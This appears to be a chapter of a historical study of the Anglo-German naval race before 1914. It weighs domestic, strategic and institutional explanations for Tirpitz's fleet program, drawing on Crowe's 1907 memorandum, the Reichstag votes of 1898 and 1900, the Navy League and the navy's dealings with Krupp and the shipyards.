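The risk theory also required the British to fight near the German coast. If they stayed away, they would not suffer the losses that were supposed to deter them. The navy office had seen part of the problem in 1900, when it listed the English Channel and the waters north of Scotland among the places where enemy cruisers could stop German shipping. Britain closed both routes in 1914 without bringing its battle fleet close to the German coast.

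Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, maintained that the fleet had nevertheless done its job. He thought it had made an attack on German trade riskier and had helped to keep the peace until July 1914. He added that Germany and Britain were on better terms in 1914 than in 1896, when Germany had hardly any navy. Britain never attacked in those years, but there is little sign that its government meant to. When Britain went to war in August 1914, the German fleet was stronger than ever. Tirpitz was defending his life's work after Germany had lost the war, and his claim that the fleet helped to keep the peace deserves less trust than his account of its purpose, which agrees with what he wrote in the 1890s.

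### The security dilemma in the North Sea

A country that arms to protect itself can make its neighbour less safe. If the neighbour arms in return, both have spent heavily and neither is safer. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. It is especially bad when the same weapons can be used for attack and defence, as battleships could in the North Sea.

Germany had a real interest in protecting its trade from a British blockade, and it needed a fleet that could at least cripple Britain's to do so. But Britain depended on its navy even more, because without it the country could have faced hunger or invasion. Germany would still have had the strongest army in Europe if it had lost its fleet. Skold estimates that in the later nineteenth century Britain usually had enough food in the country for three to six months, and that Germany, given some notice,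 could have put 2.5 million soldiers in the field.

Tirpitz thought Germany would be reasonably safe if its fleet had at least two thirds of Britain's strength, while Britain could be certain of victory only if the German fleet had two thirds or less. This left almost no room for compromise, because a comfortable margin for Britain would remove most of the risk to Britain that was supposed to protect Germany.

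Many Germans expected Britain to treat their new fleet as it had treated Denmark's a century earlier, a fear that Steinberg (1966) studied in *The Copenhagen Complex*. Denmark was neutral in 1807, but the British feared that Napoleon would get hold of its ships. That August a British army landed on the Danish island of Zealand and besieged Copenhagen. The Danes handed over their fleet after three nights of bombardment in early September, as *A Prelude to the British Bombardment of Copenhagen* relates.

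German fear of a British surprise attack had grown much stronger by 1905. That February Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read in the newspapers that war had been declared. Tirpitz still complained about the speech in his memoirs. Fisher did suggest to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, but the king was appalled, and no British government took up the idea. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming led parents in Kiel to keep their children home from school.

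The British worried about invasion. Novels by Erskine Childers and William Le Queux, in which Germany plans or carries out a landing in England, sold very well. Seligmann thinks geography partly justified the fear. After centuries of war with France, Britain had well-defended harbours along the Channel, but its North Sea coast was long and poorly protected, and much of it lay closer to German naval bases than to British ones. Lord Selborne, First Lord of the Admiralty from 1900 to 1905, warned the cabinet that the German fleet looked "designed for a possible conflict with the British fleet" (quoted in Bellin). Historians dispute how far the Admiralty as a whole shared this worry.

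Each fear had some basis in the other side's private thinking. Tirpitz had considered a raid on the Thames, and his budget department was counting on British fear of a landing. Fisher had proposed the attack the Germans feared. The two fears also strengthened each other. The Germans feared an attack before their fleet was ready, and the British feared what Germany might do once it was. The more the British worried about the completed fleet, the more reason the Germans had to think Britain might attack soon.

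### Crowe's memorandum

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, completed a long secret paper on how Britain should deal with Germany. In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, Crowe (1907) reviewed twenty years of disputes and found two explanations that fitted Germany's behaviour. Either Germany was deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, and would eventually threaten Britain's existence, or it had no such plan and only wanted more trade, influence and respect wherever it could gain them peacefully.

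Crowe saw an obvious flaw in the theory that Germany was following a deliberate plan to overthrow Britain. A government with such a plan would surely have stayed on good terms with Britain until its fleet was ready, and Germany had not. He thought it quite possible that the great German design was only "vague, confused, and unpractical statesmanship". He also accepted that Germany would be wise to build the strongest navy it could afford, whether or not it had such a plan.

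He then argued that the British government did not have to choose between the two explanations. A Germany that was only drifting might adopt a deliberate plan at any stage, and if it drifted into dominance, it would be as dangerous to other countries as if it had planned its rise. A new minister can change a country's intentions well within the twenty-year life of a battleship.

This is a strong argument for caution, but German officials could have used it too. If power is dangerous whatever its owner intends, they had every reason to fear the British navy despite British assurances. Crowe partly saw this, writing that a state supreme at sea would naturally arouse jealousy and fear everywhere. He thought Britain could make its supremacy acceptable by defending other nations' independence and keeping its markets open. So he expected other countries to judge Britain by its conduct, while advising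 Britain to judge Germany largely by its strength. The difference might be justified, because Britain's small army could not easily conquer a continental power, but this was unlikely to reassure Germans.

His advice was more moderate than his history of the disputes. He did not want Germany to become weak, since France and Russia might then dominate Europe. He thought Britain should not oppose Germany's peaceful growth or tell it how large a fleet to have, because dictating would probably make the Germans build more. But he wanted Britain to stop making concessions for nothing in return, which he compared to paying a blackmailer. He thought the best way to convince Germany that the race was hopeless was to show that "for every German ship England will inevitably lay down two".

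Crowe also believed that German pressure had made the agreement with France more hostile to Germany than the British had intended. Britain and France had begun negotiating in 1903 to settle colonial disputes. In 1905 Germany tried to break up their new friendship by threatening France over Morocco, but the threat brought the two countries closer. On Crowe's account, German diplomacy did at least as much as the fleet to make the first assumption in Tirpitz's plan false.

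Grey called Crowe's memorandum most valuable and had it sent to the prime minister and four other ministers, including Haldane. Another reader, who signed himself "F.", thought Crowe had paid too little attention to Wilhelm II, whom he compared to a cat in a cupboard that might jump out anywhere. He thought the whole situation would change in a moment under a different emperor and chancellor. If so, the intentions of Germany's leaders mattered a good deal.

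### A challenge or a spiral

Historians who hold the strategic reading differ over how much weight to give German ambition and how much to give fear. Paul Kennedy gives more to ambition. In *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), he traced the conflict to Germany's faster economic growth. By Echevarria's figures, Germany's national product doubled between 1889 and 1913, while Britain's grew by two thirds. In Kennedy's account, Britain wanted to preserve the existing distribution of power and Germany was trying to change it, partly for defensive reasons. He does not deny that domestic politics mattered, but he treats the naval program as a real attempt to change Germany's position relative to Britain.

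Jonathan Steinberg gives fear a larger role. His *Yesterday's Deterrent* (1965), a study of how Tirpitz's fleet began, made the June 1897 memorandum widely known, and its title suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons. His work on the Copenhagen fear adds a point that a purely military account of deterrence would miss, which is that people who expected a British attack wanted a fleet to prevent it, but building the fleet gave them more reason to expect one.

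The two explanations call for opposite policies, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in 1976 about such conflicts in general. A state that is deliberately testing its rival will take concessions as weakness, so the rival should stand firm. If both sides are arming out of fear, standing firm confirms their fears, and they need reassurance and limits that each can check. Either policy can do harm if a government misjudges which situation it is in.

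The German side of the race looks more like a deliberate challenge, at least in its early years. Tirpitz named Britain as the main enemy in 1897 and settled most of the program in 1900, before Fisher concentrated the British fleet. In 1905, when German fear of an attack was greatest, the emperor and others pressed Tirpitz for a large increase. He recalls that he refused and offered to resign in early 1906, partly because a bigger program might have brought a threat of war. The amendment of 1906 supports his account, since it added only the six large cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900. If fear had been the main cause of German building, the program should have grown fastest at this time.

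Echevarria also doubts that fear was the main cause. He argues that governments before 1914 used arms programs to intimidate their rivals, and saw opportunities as well as threats. Britain's program looks more like a response to German building, although British leaders also wanted to keep a supremacy that other countries had never agreed to.

But fear affected what Germans would support. Tirpitz writes that the British measures of 1904 and 1905 alienated a broad section of German society, and that the emperor's demand for more ships owed much to a campaign by the Navy League, a mass lobby for the fleet. Crowe expected the Germans to lose heart when they saw Britain building two ships for each of theirs. Churchill later wrote, in a passage Bellin quotes, that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that its efforts had left it further behind. But the Navy League could cite the same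 British ships as proof that Germany needed a larger fleet.

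## The case that the navy office, sea-power ideas and prestige drove the program

In 1894 Tirpitz, then chief of staff at the navy's High Command, proposed a fleet of 17 battleships for a war against France and Russia. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19, but by then he was planning against Britain. Because the intended enemy had changed far more than the fleet, historians who hold the institutional reading infer that the navy wanted battleships first and looked for reasons afterwards. Some emphasize a theory of sea power that many officers had come to believe, while others emphasize Tirpitz's desire for money and authority. Several political scientists add that Germany wanted to be recognized as a world power.

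### Mahan and the uses of a fleet in peacetime

*The German School of Naval Thought* (Hobson 1996) begins with the navy's low standing. The army had won the wars that created the German Empire, and for the next 25 years the navy's main job was to guard the coast. Ambitious officers resented this. In 1884 Caprivi, then head of the Admiralty and later chancellor, wrote to Bismarck that in the next war the navy must "under all circumstances buy itself into the history of Germany". Hobson takes this to mean that the navy wanted to attack whether or not doing so made military sense.

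Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval captain, gave such officers a better argument in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890). Mahan taught that a navy wins command of the sea by destroying the enemy's battle fleet. Tirpitz had believed in the decisive battle since the 1870s, a belief that Hobson traces to Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of land warfare. He took a different claim from Mahan, that a country can win and keep overseas markets in peacetime only if it has a navy to match its trade. On this view, a battle fleet was useful even if it never fought. The claim also set no upper limit on the fleet, because German trade kept growing.

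Both ideas appear in Service Memorandum IX, which Tirpitz wrote in 1894. In the military part, he reasoned that a weaker fleet would probably stay in harbour and that an attacker therefore needed at least a third more ships than the defender. Germany had to be able to beat either the French northern fleet or the Russian Baltic fleet before they joined, so this ratio gave a definite number of ships. Elsewhere he wrote that world trade, industry, colonies and, to some extent, deep-sea fishing were impossible without a fleet that could take the offensive.

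The military rule conflicted with the risk theory once Britain was the enemy. Under the rule, Britain would need 80 capital ships, a third more than Germany's 60, to attack with confidence. But under the risk theory, 60 German ships would have a fair chance even against 90, half as many again. Hobson concludes that the risk fleet failed Tirpitz's own test. The two calculations do not measure quite the same thing, since a fleet can deter an attack by threatening damage even if it is unlikely to win. Still, the risk fleet would have had to wait for the enemy, and Tirpitz had written in 1894 that a navy destroys its own morale by waiting passively.

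He had also noticed the problem of geography. In notes for his June 1897 meeting with the emperor, he wrote that France could cut off two thirds to three quarters of Germany's imports in the Channel and north of Britain while the German fleet waited at home. He added, "But this is not my business." Britain was even better placed to cut off those imports.

Hobson explains these gaps by distinguishing two meanings of sea power. In war, a fleet's strength depends on the size of the enemy's. In the ideology Tirpitz adopted, every additional battleship gives a country more influence in peacetime, largely regardless of what other countries build. Someone who believed this could keep building after Britain had pulled ahead, and Crowe's ratio of two British ships to every German one would not have discouraged him.

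Kennedy suggested a simpler explanation, that Tirpitz probably meant to overtake the British navy eventually. That would at least make sense of the numbers. In November 1905 Tirpitz did mention an eventual "offensive fleet", though he thought it would be irresponsible to announce it. Hobson doubts that he was naive enough to expect Britain not to respond while he built it. Even with a larger fleet, the British Isles would still have lain between Germany and the Atlantic.

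Hobson also reinterprets Tirpitz's remark about the fleet as a palliative against Social Democrats. He thinks Tirpitz was borrowing any argument that might help. In an article of November 1894, Mahan had called national rivalry "the true antidote to what is bad in socialism". Tirpitz made his remark thirteen months later, when the High Command's requests for ships had got nowhere and his career had stalled. The two medical metaphors are strikingly similar, but this does not prove that Tirpitz had read the article, and he may have sincerely believed the argument even if he borrowed it.

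People who accepted Mahan's ideas did not all want the same fleet. Curt von Maltzahn, a boyhood friend of Tirpitz who taught at the naval academy, believed in sea power just as strongly but wanted to build cruisers for overseas service first. Hobson thinks the emperor and the nationalist deputies would have been content with cruisers for some years. If so, the ideology explains Germany's desire for a large navy much better than its choice of a battle fleet in the North Sea. Hobson does not claim to know how far Tirpitz believed his own arguments, because they served Tirpitz's interests so well.

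### Tirpitz as a department head

Patrick Kelly, an American historian, pays more attention to those interests. His *Strategy, Tactics, and Turf Wars* (2002) covers Tirpitz's years at the High Command, from 1892 to 1895. The High Command planned operations, so it had as good a claim as the Imperial Naval Office to decide what the navy needed. Tirpitz pressed that claim against Hollmann, the head of the Naval Office. After he replaced Hollmann, he argued that the office should decide, and in 1899 the emperor dissolved the High Command and divided up its powers.

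A review of Kelly's later biography, *Tirpitz and the Imperial German Navy*, on the military history site StrategyPage notes that Tirpitz had commanded nothing since 1897 and had very little influence once the war stopped construction. His power came from building ships, and in 1897 he had already set aside the question of a blockade as not his business.

Tirpitz also tried to silence other views of what the navy should build. In 1899 Maltzahn was about to publish a book recommending that a weaker navy avoid battle and set aside some money for cruisers. Self recounts in *Primacy of Maritime Strategy in Naval Shipbuilding* (2023) how Tirpitz used his access to the emperor to stop the book and to keep officers from discussing it in public. In 1898 Tirpitz had ordered the distribution of a German translation of Mahan.

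The best evidence that Tirpitz put his department first is that he changed his arguments more readily than the building rate he wanted. Hobson describes a steady three capital ships a year as Tirpitz's main goal. In 1903 his budget department considered several ways to secure it, including a request for a new double squadron. Tirpitz at one time held out for an agreement with Britain that allowed Germany three capital ships for every four British ones. By 1911 he was claiming that a worse ratio, two German ships for every three British, would give Germany a good chance of defending itself, but he still wanted three ships a year.

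Kelly's approach also casts doubt on the role Kehr gave to industry. *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir 1982) studied how the navy office tried to coordinate and control the many firms that built the fleet. If the steelmakers had been in charge, most of the pressure would probably have run from the firms to the navy office.

But almost every minister wants a larger budget, and Hollmann had failed to get one. To explain why Tirpitz succeeded, Kelly's account has to include something outside the navy office, either the parties that voted for the ships or a public that had begun to care about them. Hobson accepts this, and thinks there would have been no fleet if the German middle classes had opposed overseas expansion, whatever the emperor and his ministers wanted.

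### The same demands in the United States

Around 1900, American naval officers asked for much the same things as German officers. In 1903 the US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers, proposed a fleet of 48 battleships by 1920. The United States had no emperor trying to escape parliament's control and no landed nobility that needed a grain tariff, and its socialists were much weaker than Germany's.

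Bönker's *Militarism in a Global Age* (2012) compares navalism, the belief that sea power decides which nations rise and fall, in Germany and the United States. According to the publisher's summary on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book, officers in both countries saw themselves as a professional elite with expert knowledge of the world's oceans and markets. They thought that an industrial nation needed global influence, and that this required both a strong navy and government by people like themselves. Seligmann notes in a review of the book that Germany and the United States soon had the second and third largest navies in the world.

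Hobson's history suggests why the German and American navies took to Mahan. Both were young and had little experience of war at sea, and neither mattered much to its country's defence. Germany founded a naval academy for advanced study in 1872 and the United States opened its Naval War College in 1884, before Britain or France had anything similar. The teachers had few battles from their own navies to study, so they relied on general principles from land warfare. They also clearly stood to gain from theories that made navies important.

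The comparison with the United States is a serious problem for the domestic reading. If officers demanded large battle fleets in a country without Germany's class conflicts, those conflicts were not necessary to produce the demand. They may still have affected how the legislature responded. Congress voted on battleships year by year and never adopted the General Board's plan, while the Reichstag committed itself by law to a building program. Kehr tries to explain that commitment by a political bargain and Berghahn by a domestic crisis. Navalism alone does not explain it.

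Bönker treats Germany as distinct from other naval powers. A review in the *American Historical Review*, quoted on the bookshop's page, contrasts his book with the work of Kehr, Berghahn and Wehler but adds that he knows the archives too well to accept the revisionist view completely. In his account, the two navies differed less in their initial aims than in where they ended up.

### Battleships as a claim to rank

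Tirpitz visited the emperor at his hunting lodge in Rominten in 1899 to discuss doubling the fleet. Tirpitz expected four world powers in the coming century: Russia, Britain, the United States and Germany. He said that with 45 battleships Germany would be so strong that Britain would lose any inclination to attack and would concede to the emperor enough *Seegeltung* for a great world policy. Historians usually translate the word as sea power, but *Geltung* also means standing or recognition, which a country has only if others grant it.

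The political scientist Michelle Murray builds her explanation on this dependence. Spoolstra (2020) summarizes a talk Murray gave on her book *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*. Her general hypothesis is that a peaceful transition is more likely if established powers recognize a rising power socially, and that instability or war is more likely if they refuse. Germany before 1914 is her main case. Battleships mattered in this struggle because all the leading powers had them, so having them was a visible way to claim membership in that group.

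Jonathan Renshon, another political scientist, makes a related argument in *Fighting for Status* (2017). He argues that when leaders think their country deserves much more status than other countries give it, they are more willing to use or threaten force to close the gap. Germany had a fast-growing economy and the best army in Europe but a small navy and few colonies, so its leaders had reason to feel such a gap.

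A desire for status explains the vagueness of German aims better than the other accounts do. Crowe complained that he could not find a consistent purpose behind German demands. A government that mainly wanted others to treat it as an equal might pick quarrels over places it did not much need, as Germany did in Morocco. The desire for status could also explain why Germany kept building after the military case had weakened, since having the second largest navy in the world still brought prestige.

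Murray also contrasts Germany with the United States, whose rise Britain accepted, and attributes the difference to recognition. But an ocean separated the American fleet from Britain, while the German fleet was a day's steaming from the English coast and belonged to a country with an enormous army. Because the country that received recognition was also the one Britain could accept at less risk, the comparison cannot easily separate the effects of recognition and safety.

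The status argument also does not explain why Germany needed 38 battleships in 1900 instead of 25, or why it wanted more replacements in 1908. If Hobson is right that Wilhelm would have been happy with cruisers, prestige did not require battleships either.

### Fleet reviews and launches

Many Germans and Britons saw a ship launched or read about a fleet review in the newspapers. In *The Great Naval Game* (2007), the historian Jan Rüger called these events "naval theatre". Governments had a military reason to stage them, because a fleet can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. They were also showing their own citizens what kind of nation they belonged to.

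This second purpose was especially important in Germany, which had existed as a single state only since 1871. The army was steeped in Prussian tradition, but Park argues in *The Nationalist Fleet* that the navy could shape its identity as a strictly German organization. A Bavarian Catholic who disliked the Prussian army could still be proud of a German battleship. Hobson counts the navy and the Reichstag as the Empire's only truly national institutions.

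Bönker uses Rüger's work to explain why the two publics remained hostile after Britain had effectively won the race. Naval ceremonies such as fleet reviews presented the navies as rivals and encouraged people to see the race as a contest between nations, so they stayed interested even when the ratio of ships was unfavourable. The ceremonies also help explain how battleships became popular with people who gained nothing from a tariff or a steel contract. But both countries held them, and neither needed sixty capital ships to do so. Rüger's account explains the public mood better than it explains the terms of the Navy Laws.

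### What the three readings predict

The accounts in the institutional reading differ on some points. If Tirpitz was defending his department, he would have resisted any agreement that reduced his building rate, however politely Britain treated Germany. If Germany mainly wanted recognition, Britain might have secured a slower program by offering a treaty between equals. The table gives the predictions of each reading in its simplest form, and a historian who combines two readings would expect something in between.

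| | Domestic reading | Strategic reading | Institutional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pushes for the first Navy Law? | Industrialists, landowners and the politicians who bring them together | Leaders who want a means of pressure on Britain or protection from it | The navy office, which then looks for allies |
| Does building follow the rival's building? | Little; it follows elections, tariffs and taxes | Yes, though a planned challenge may start without a British move | Little; the office keeps to a steady rate and cites British ships to justify it |
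| Is a deal available? | Only if the groups that gain from the fleet get something else | Yes, if both sides mainly fear each other; hardly, if Germany wants to change the balance | Not while the navy office can block it; perhaps, if Britain offers equal rank |
| What stops the race? | The coalition splits, often over who pays | One side cannot keep up, or a greater danger appears elsewhere | The army wins the contest for money, or the emperor stops backing the navy office |

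## Who got the Navy Laws passed

If industrialists and landowners agreed on the fleet as part of a bargain, there should be evidence of it in the Reichstag. Deputies voted by name on the main clauses of the 1898 law, and newspapers printed the results. The deputies' speeches, the date of the grain tariff and the navy's dealings with its shipbuilders are also evidence, but they are harder to interpret.

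### How the parties voted

On 24 March 1898 the Reichstag voted 212 to 139 for the clause that fixed the size of the fleet. Two days later it voted 193 to 118 for the clause that required the navy to replace its old ships indefinitely. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Marine*, the navy entry in the index to the debates, gives both totals. The deputies never held a roll-call vote on the law as a whole.

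The table shows how the parties voted on the first clause. It combines *Die Marinevorlage im Reichstag*, the Karlsruher Zeitung's report of the debate, with *Nach der Entscheidung*, an article in the Volksblatt, a Social Democratic paper from Halle.

| Party | Main supporters | Vote on the size of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives and Reichspartei | Landowners, and some heavy industrialists in the Reichspartei | All for |
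| National Liberals | Industry and the Protestant middle class | All for |
| Radical Union | Merchants and bankers | All for |
| Centre | Catholics of all classes | 59 for, 31 against |
| Antisemites | Small traders and farmers | Most for |
| Two left-liberal People's Parties | Lower middle class | All against |
| Social Democrats | Industrial workers | All against |
| Bavarian Peasants' League | Small farmers | All against |
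| Poles, Hanoverian Guelphs, Alsatians and one Dane | National and regional minorities | All against |

The Centre could have defeated the clause. If 37 of the 59 Centre deputies who voted for it had voted against it, the government would have lost by one vote. If all 59 had abstained, the clause would still have passed by 153 to 139, but only because more opponents than supporters were absent that day. A left-liberal newspaper, whose figures the Volksblatt reprinted, counted 28 absent opponents and 17 absent supporters. If every other deputy had been present and voted while those 59 abstained, the two sides would have been almost level.

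The Conservatives had about seventy seats, so they could have defeated the clause too. The Centre was arguably decisive because its votes were in doubt, while the Conservatives seldom refused the emperor a military bill. Kehr would not have accepted that reasoning, because he thought the landowners needed a reward before they would accept the fleet. We can tell from the roll call which parties the government needed, but not what it had to give them.

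The government depended on the Centre even more in 1900. The second Navy Law passed on 12 June by 201 votes to 103, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Marine* for that session. The Conservatives, the Reichspartei and the National Liberals had won only 123 of the 397 seats at the election of June 1898, so at least 78 of the votes for the law must have come from other deputies. The Centre had 102 deputies, and no other party willing to vote for a fleet was large enough to supply most of those votes.

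### Why the Centre agreed

The Centre's speakers presented the law as a fair exchange with the government. Peter Spahn reminded the house of Ludwig Windthorst, who had led the party until his death in 1891. During a dispute over the army, Windthorst had been prepared to grant money by a kind of subscription if the government made no new demands for an agreed period. He had thought both sides would benefit. Tirpitz made a similar offer. He told the deputies that nothing could be safer for them than to bind the naval administration by law, and that his bill was meant to rule out limitless plans.

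The bill also asked for less than many people had feared. The sociologist Max Weber commented at the time that its unexpectedly small demands, and the navy office's sensible defence of them, had embarrassed its opponents. His remark appears in *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*, a study of how the navy raised and managed public expectations. A Reichstag committee then added the six-year cap on spending and a clause barring the government from covering the extra cost by raising taxes on goods of mass consumption. Centre deputies could therefore tell Catholic workers and farmers that they would not have to pay for the ships.

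Eugen Richter, who led the larger of the People's Parties, replied that no parliament in the world would tie its own hands in this way, and he expected a bigger navy bill to follow. Rudolf von Bennigsen, the National Liberal leader, mocked him for attacking a future bill because he could find so little wrong with the present one. The bigger bill arrived less than two years later. Tirpitz and the Centre had each accepted the law partly because it seemed to bind the other side, but it turned out to bind Tirpitz much less than the Centre.

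Kehr thought the Centre's reward was its commanding position in the Reichstag, and the debate gives him some support. Bennigsen called it gratifying progress that so large a party had changed its attitude to great national questions. The Volksblatt observed that Catholics were no longer being called enemies of the empire, and that even the most reactionary members of the government were flattering Ernst Lieber, the Centre's leader. But the Centre won no obvious religious concession. At the bill's first reading, speakers had brought up the law that banned the Jesuits from Germany, and the ban remained in force until 1917.

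Fear of an election may also have motivated the Centre. Bennigsen said some conservatives and liberals had told him that the bill's defeat would not be such a misfortune, because the fleet would make an excellent slogan if the emperor dissolved the Reichstag. He did not share their confidence, but the Centre had to consider the risk.

Supporting the fleet was politically damaging in the south. Every Bavarian Centre deputy voted against it except Georg von Hertling, a professor from Munich. Hertling had once told a meeting that the next ten years belonged to agriculture. A Catholic newspaper in Regensburg now wrote that an honest man would have said they belonged to the fleet, and Hertling announced that he would not stand for re-election.

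### What the landowners got

The Bavarian dissenters often represented small farmers. Hilpert, who spoke for the Bavarian Peasants' League, said that its members were as patriotic as the bill's supporters but could not cheer for it while agriculture was doing so badly. The large landowners of the Prussian east had much the same complaint, yet their party voted for the bill without a single defection. Kehr attributes the difference to a promise the government had made to the landowners.

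Landowners in the Reichstag may not have needed much inducement to support the 1898 law. Wilhelm von Kardorff of the Reichspartei, himself a landowner, was asked why deputies who had resisted earlier requests for ships now supported them. He answered that they had hesitated as long as a larger fleet seemed to require higher taxes, and that it no longer did. The government planned to borrow about 190 million marks for the navy over the period of the law, so a landowner who was indifferent to battleships could please the emperor at little immediate cost.

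The second law cost much more, and the landowners liked it less. The Spectator (1900) reported a "fierce dislike felt for it by all landlords" and treated its passage as a triumph for the emperor. This was a British magazine's impression, and "all" must be an exaggeration, but farming was a constant theme of the debate. For the first reading alone, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index lists nine passages on agriculture and the navy bill, and four on trade treaties.

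When the Reichstag passed the navy bill in June 1900, it also adopted two resolutions in the landowners' favour. In one, it asked the chancellor to open Germany's borders to foreign farm workers, whom the large estates needed at harvest time. In the other, it asked the government to tax saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in proportion to its sweetness, so that saccharin would lose its price advantage over beet sugar. Both resolutions were only requests, and neither was worth nearly as much to the estates as a higher grain duty. If the government offered concessions for the landowners' votes, the main one must have been the prospect of the tariff.

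### Which came first

The table sets the fleet beside the alliance between industry and agriculture.

| Date | Fleet | Alliance and tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Tirpitz proposes 17 battleships | Caprivi lowers the duty on Russian grain |
| Summer 1897 | Tirpitz takes office and drafts the navy bill | Miquel calls on industry and landowners to rally together |
| March 1898 | The Reichstag accepts the first Navy Law | |
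| June 1898 | | The Social Democrats gain 12 seats at the election |
| August 1899 | | Prussian Conservatives defeat a canal bill that industry wanted |
| June 1900 | The Reichstag accepts the second Navy Law | |
| May 1901 | | Miquel resigns after a second canal bill fails |
| December 1902 | | The Reichstag passes the higher grain tariff |

Tirpitz proposed a battle fleet in 1894, before the alliance existed, so the alliance cannot have been the origin of the plan. It could still explain why the plan passed, since a landowner might well have voted for ships in 1900 if he expected a tariff in 1902. Largely the same parties voted for the ships and the tariff.

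The canal dispute makes it less likely that industry and agriculture had a working agreement to support each other's projects. The emperor and the industrialists of the Ruhr wanted a waterway from the Rhine to the Elbe. The landowners feared that it would bring cheap foreign grain into the interior, and in August 1899 their deputies in the Prussian parliament voted it down, although this was an obvious occasion to use such an agreement. Ten months later most Conservatives voted for a fleet twice the size of the one in the first Navy Law, so their support for the fleet evidently did not depend on good relations with industry.

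The timeline shows little sign before 1902 of the bargain Kehr describes, in which industry accepted higher food prices in return for ships. A defender of Kehr could answer that the canal quarrel gave the government more reason to promise a tariff, since it now had angry landowners to win back, but that would be a deal between the government and the landowners.

### The campaign for public support

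Tirpitz acted as though he still had to win the votes for the navy bill. In August 1897 Philipp zu Eulenburg, the ambassador in Vienna and a close friend of Emperor Wilhelm, wrote to warn him that many Germans saw the coming bill as a way of indulging his hobby. Eulenburg advised him to keep quiet and let the experts speak. Wilhelm agreed, and promised to use his "beak" only for eating, drinking and smoking. He also described the campaign Tirpitz had already begun, saying that a large new office was supplying 1,000 to 1,500 newspapers with material about the sea and that professors in the university towns were willing to help.

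Staff at the news bureau of the Imperial Naval Office collected everything published about the navy, passed selected information to journalists, and adapted their message to different social groups. The "fleet professors", among them the historian Dietrich Schäfer, wrote articles and gave lectures on why German trade needed protection. Tirpitz visited the German princes and Bismarck, who said he would have preferred more cruisers but would vote for the bill if he sat in the Reichstag. In the Reichstag, Tirpitz handed out simple tables showing how the fleet would grow.

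The campaign makes sense if Tirpitz thought that the votes of the Centre and the liberals were uncertain and that public opinion might move them. It is hard to say exactly how much it achieved. In 1897 attackers killed two German missionaries in China, and Germany responded by occupying the bay of Kiaochow. In December the navy sent ships to Haiti over the arrest of a German citizen. These events gave newspapers better arguments for a fleet than an official could have invented. Bennigsen referred to China when he warned that dissolving the Reichstag would weaken Germany abroad. He also told the deputies that they would probably have very hard struggles with the English. When he gave figures for the growth of German trade, Wilhelm Liebknecht of the Social Democrats called out that it had grown without a fleet.

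### The Navy League

The German Navy League played no part in passing the first law, because it was founded only afterwards, in April 1898. Its founders were mostly men of high standing, and heavy industry had by far the most influence among them. Krupp was an early backer, and Prince Heinrich, the emperor's brother, became the League's patron. *Die Ära Tirpitz* explains that the founders wanted to forestall any popular organization that the navy could not control. Members were supposed to pass on the news bureau's material without revealing its source, so that each new navy bill would appear to have the nation's support.

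At this stage the League fits Kehr's picture quite well. But in late 1899 a public scandal over its ties to Krupp forced out its secretary, the journalist Victor Schweinburg, and after the second Navy Law its leaders were no longer sure what it was for. Some wanted a mass following. From 1902 they gave the regional branches more freedom, and the League increasingly ran its own campaigns. Mollin puts its membership at around a million, though most belonged through other clubs that had joined as a body. There were too few steelmakers and landowners to fill an organization of that size, and Mollin describes its core as the educated middle class.

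Between 1904 and 1908, influential branches of the Navy League demanded more ships than Tirpitz had asked for. When he introduced the 1908 bill, the League's magazine wrote that it had caused great disappointment in nationalist circles, and reminded readers that the emperor himself had said Germany bitterly needed a strong fleet. These demands were a problem for Tirpitz, who had persuaded the Reichstag by seeming moderate and methodical. Ludwig von Würtzburg, the head of the Bavarian branch, took Tirpitz's side and complained that the League was pretending to know better than the experts. Industry also wanted more ships, but it did not direct the League's radicals.

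### Krupp and the shipyards

In June 1900 August Bebel told the Reichstag that Krupp and a few ironworks would together make at least 130 million marks from the new armoured ships, according to *Duitse Rijksdag neemt nieuwe Vlootwet aan*, an article in a Dutch chronicle. The charge was consistent with Kehr's argument, and it was plausible because Krupp and one firm on the Saar produced all of Germany's armour plate. But the historian Michael Epkenhans, who re-examined the supposed alliance between Krupp and Tirpitz in *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914* (2000), argues that it was politicians and military officials who defined the arms race.

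The way the navy placed its orders supports him. In 1898 Krupp's shipyard at Kiel, the Germaniawerft, made the lowest bid for a battleship, but the navy gave the order to Blohm & Voss of Hamburg because it wanted that yard's floating dock and repair shops available in a war. In 1901 Tirpitz suggested that the Germaniawerft might get a battleship order if Krupp cut the price of armour plate, including plate the navy had already ordered. His officials calculated that the reduction saved about 1.5 million marks in that year's budget. Later in 1901 he gave the Germaniawerft an order for another battleship, partly to relieve unemployment in Kiel and partly, as he noted, to put Krupp under an obligation.

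The private yards did well at first, and their average dividend rose from 7.9 per cent in 1898 to almost 11 per cent in 1901. Tirpitz had encouraged them to expand, and they built far more capacity than they could use. When orders for merchant ships collapsed in 1907 and 1908, the yards competed so fiercely for naval work that the price of a warship no longer covered the cost of building it. The average dividend fell to 3.5 per cent in 1909. In the last years before the war, Blohm & Voss was the only builder of large warships that still paid a dividend.

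Political connections were of limited use to shipbuilders. In 1911 the Howaldt yard in Kiel was close to bankruptcy. The chairman of its supervisory board, Hermann Paasche, was also a National Liberal deputy whose party had voted for every navy bill, and he supported the yard's request for a large order. Tirpitz gave the yard nothing beyond the small cruiser it already had, and told Paasche it should look for other customers. He had also turned down the shipbuilders in 1905 and 1906, when they joined the campaign for more than three capital ships a year.

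But the yards' weakness sometimes affected the navy's decisions. In the autumn of 1908 the Schichau yard in Danzig was about to dismiss large numbers of workers, and the director of the state dockyard there feared that unrest would spread to his own men. The navy office promised Schichau a battleship before the Reichstag had voted the money. Schichau began preparations at once, which looked in Britain like a secret acceleration of the German program. The promise brought one order forward and had serious diplomatic consequences, but it did not add a ship to the program.

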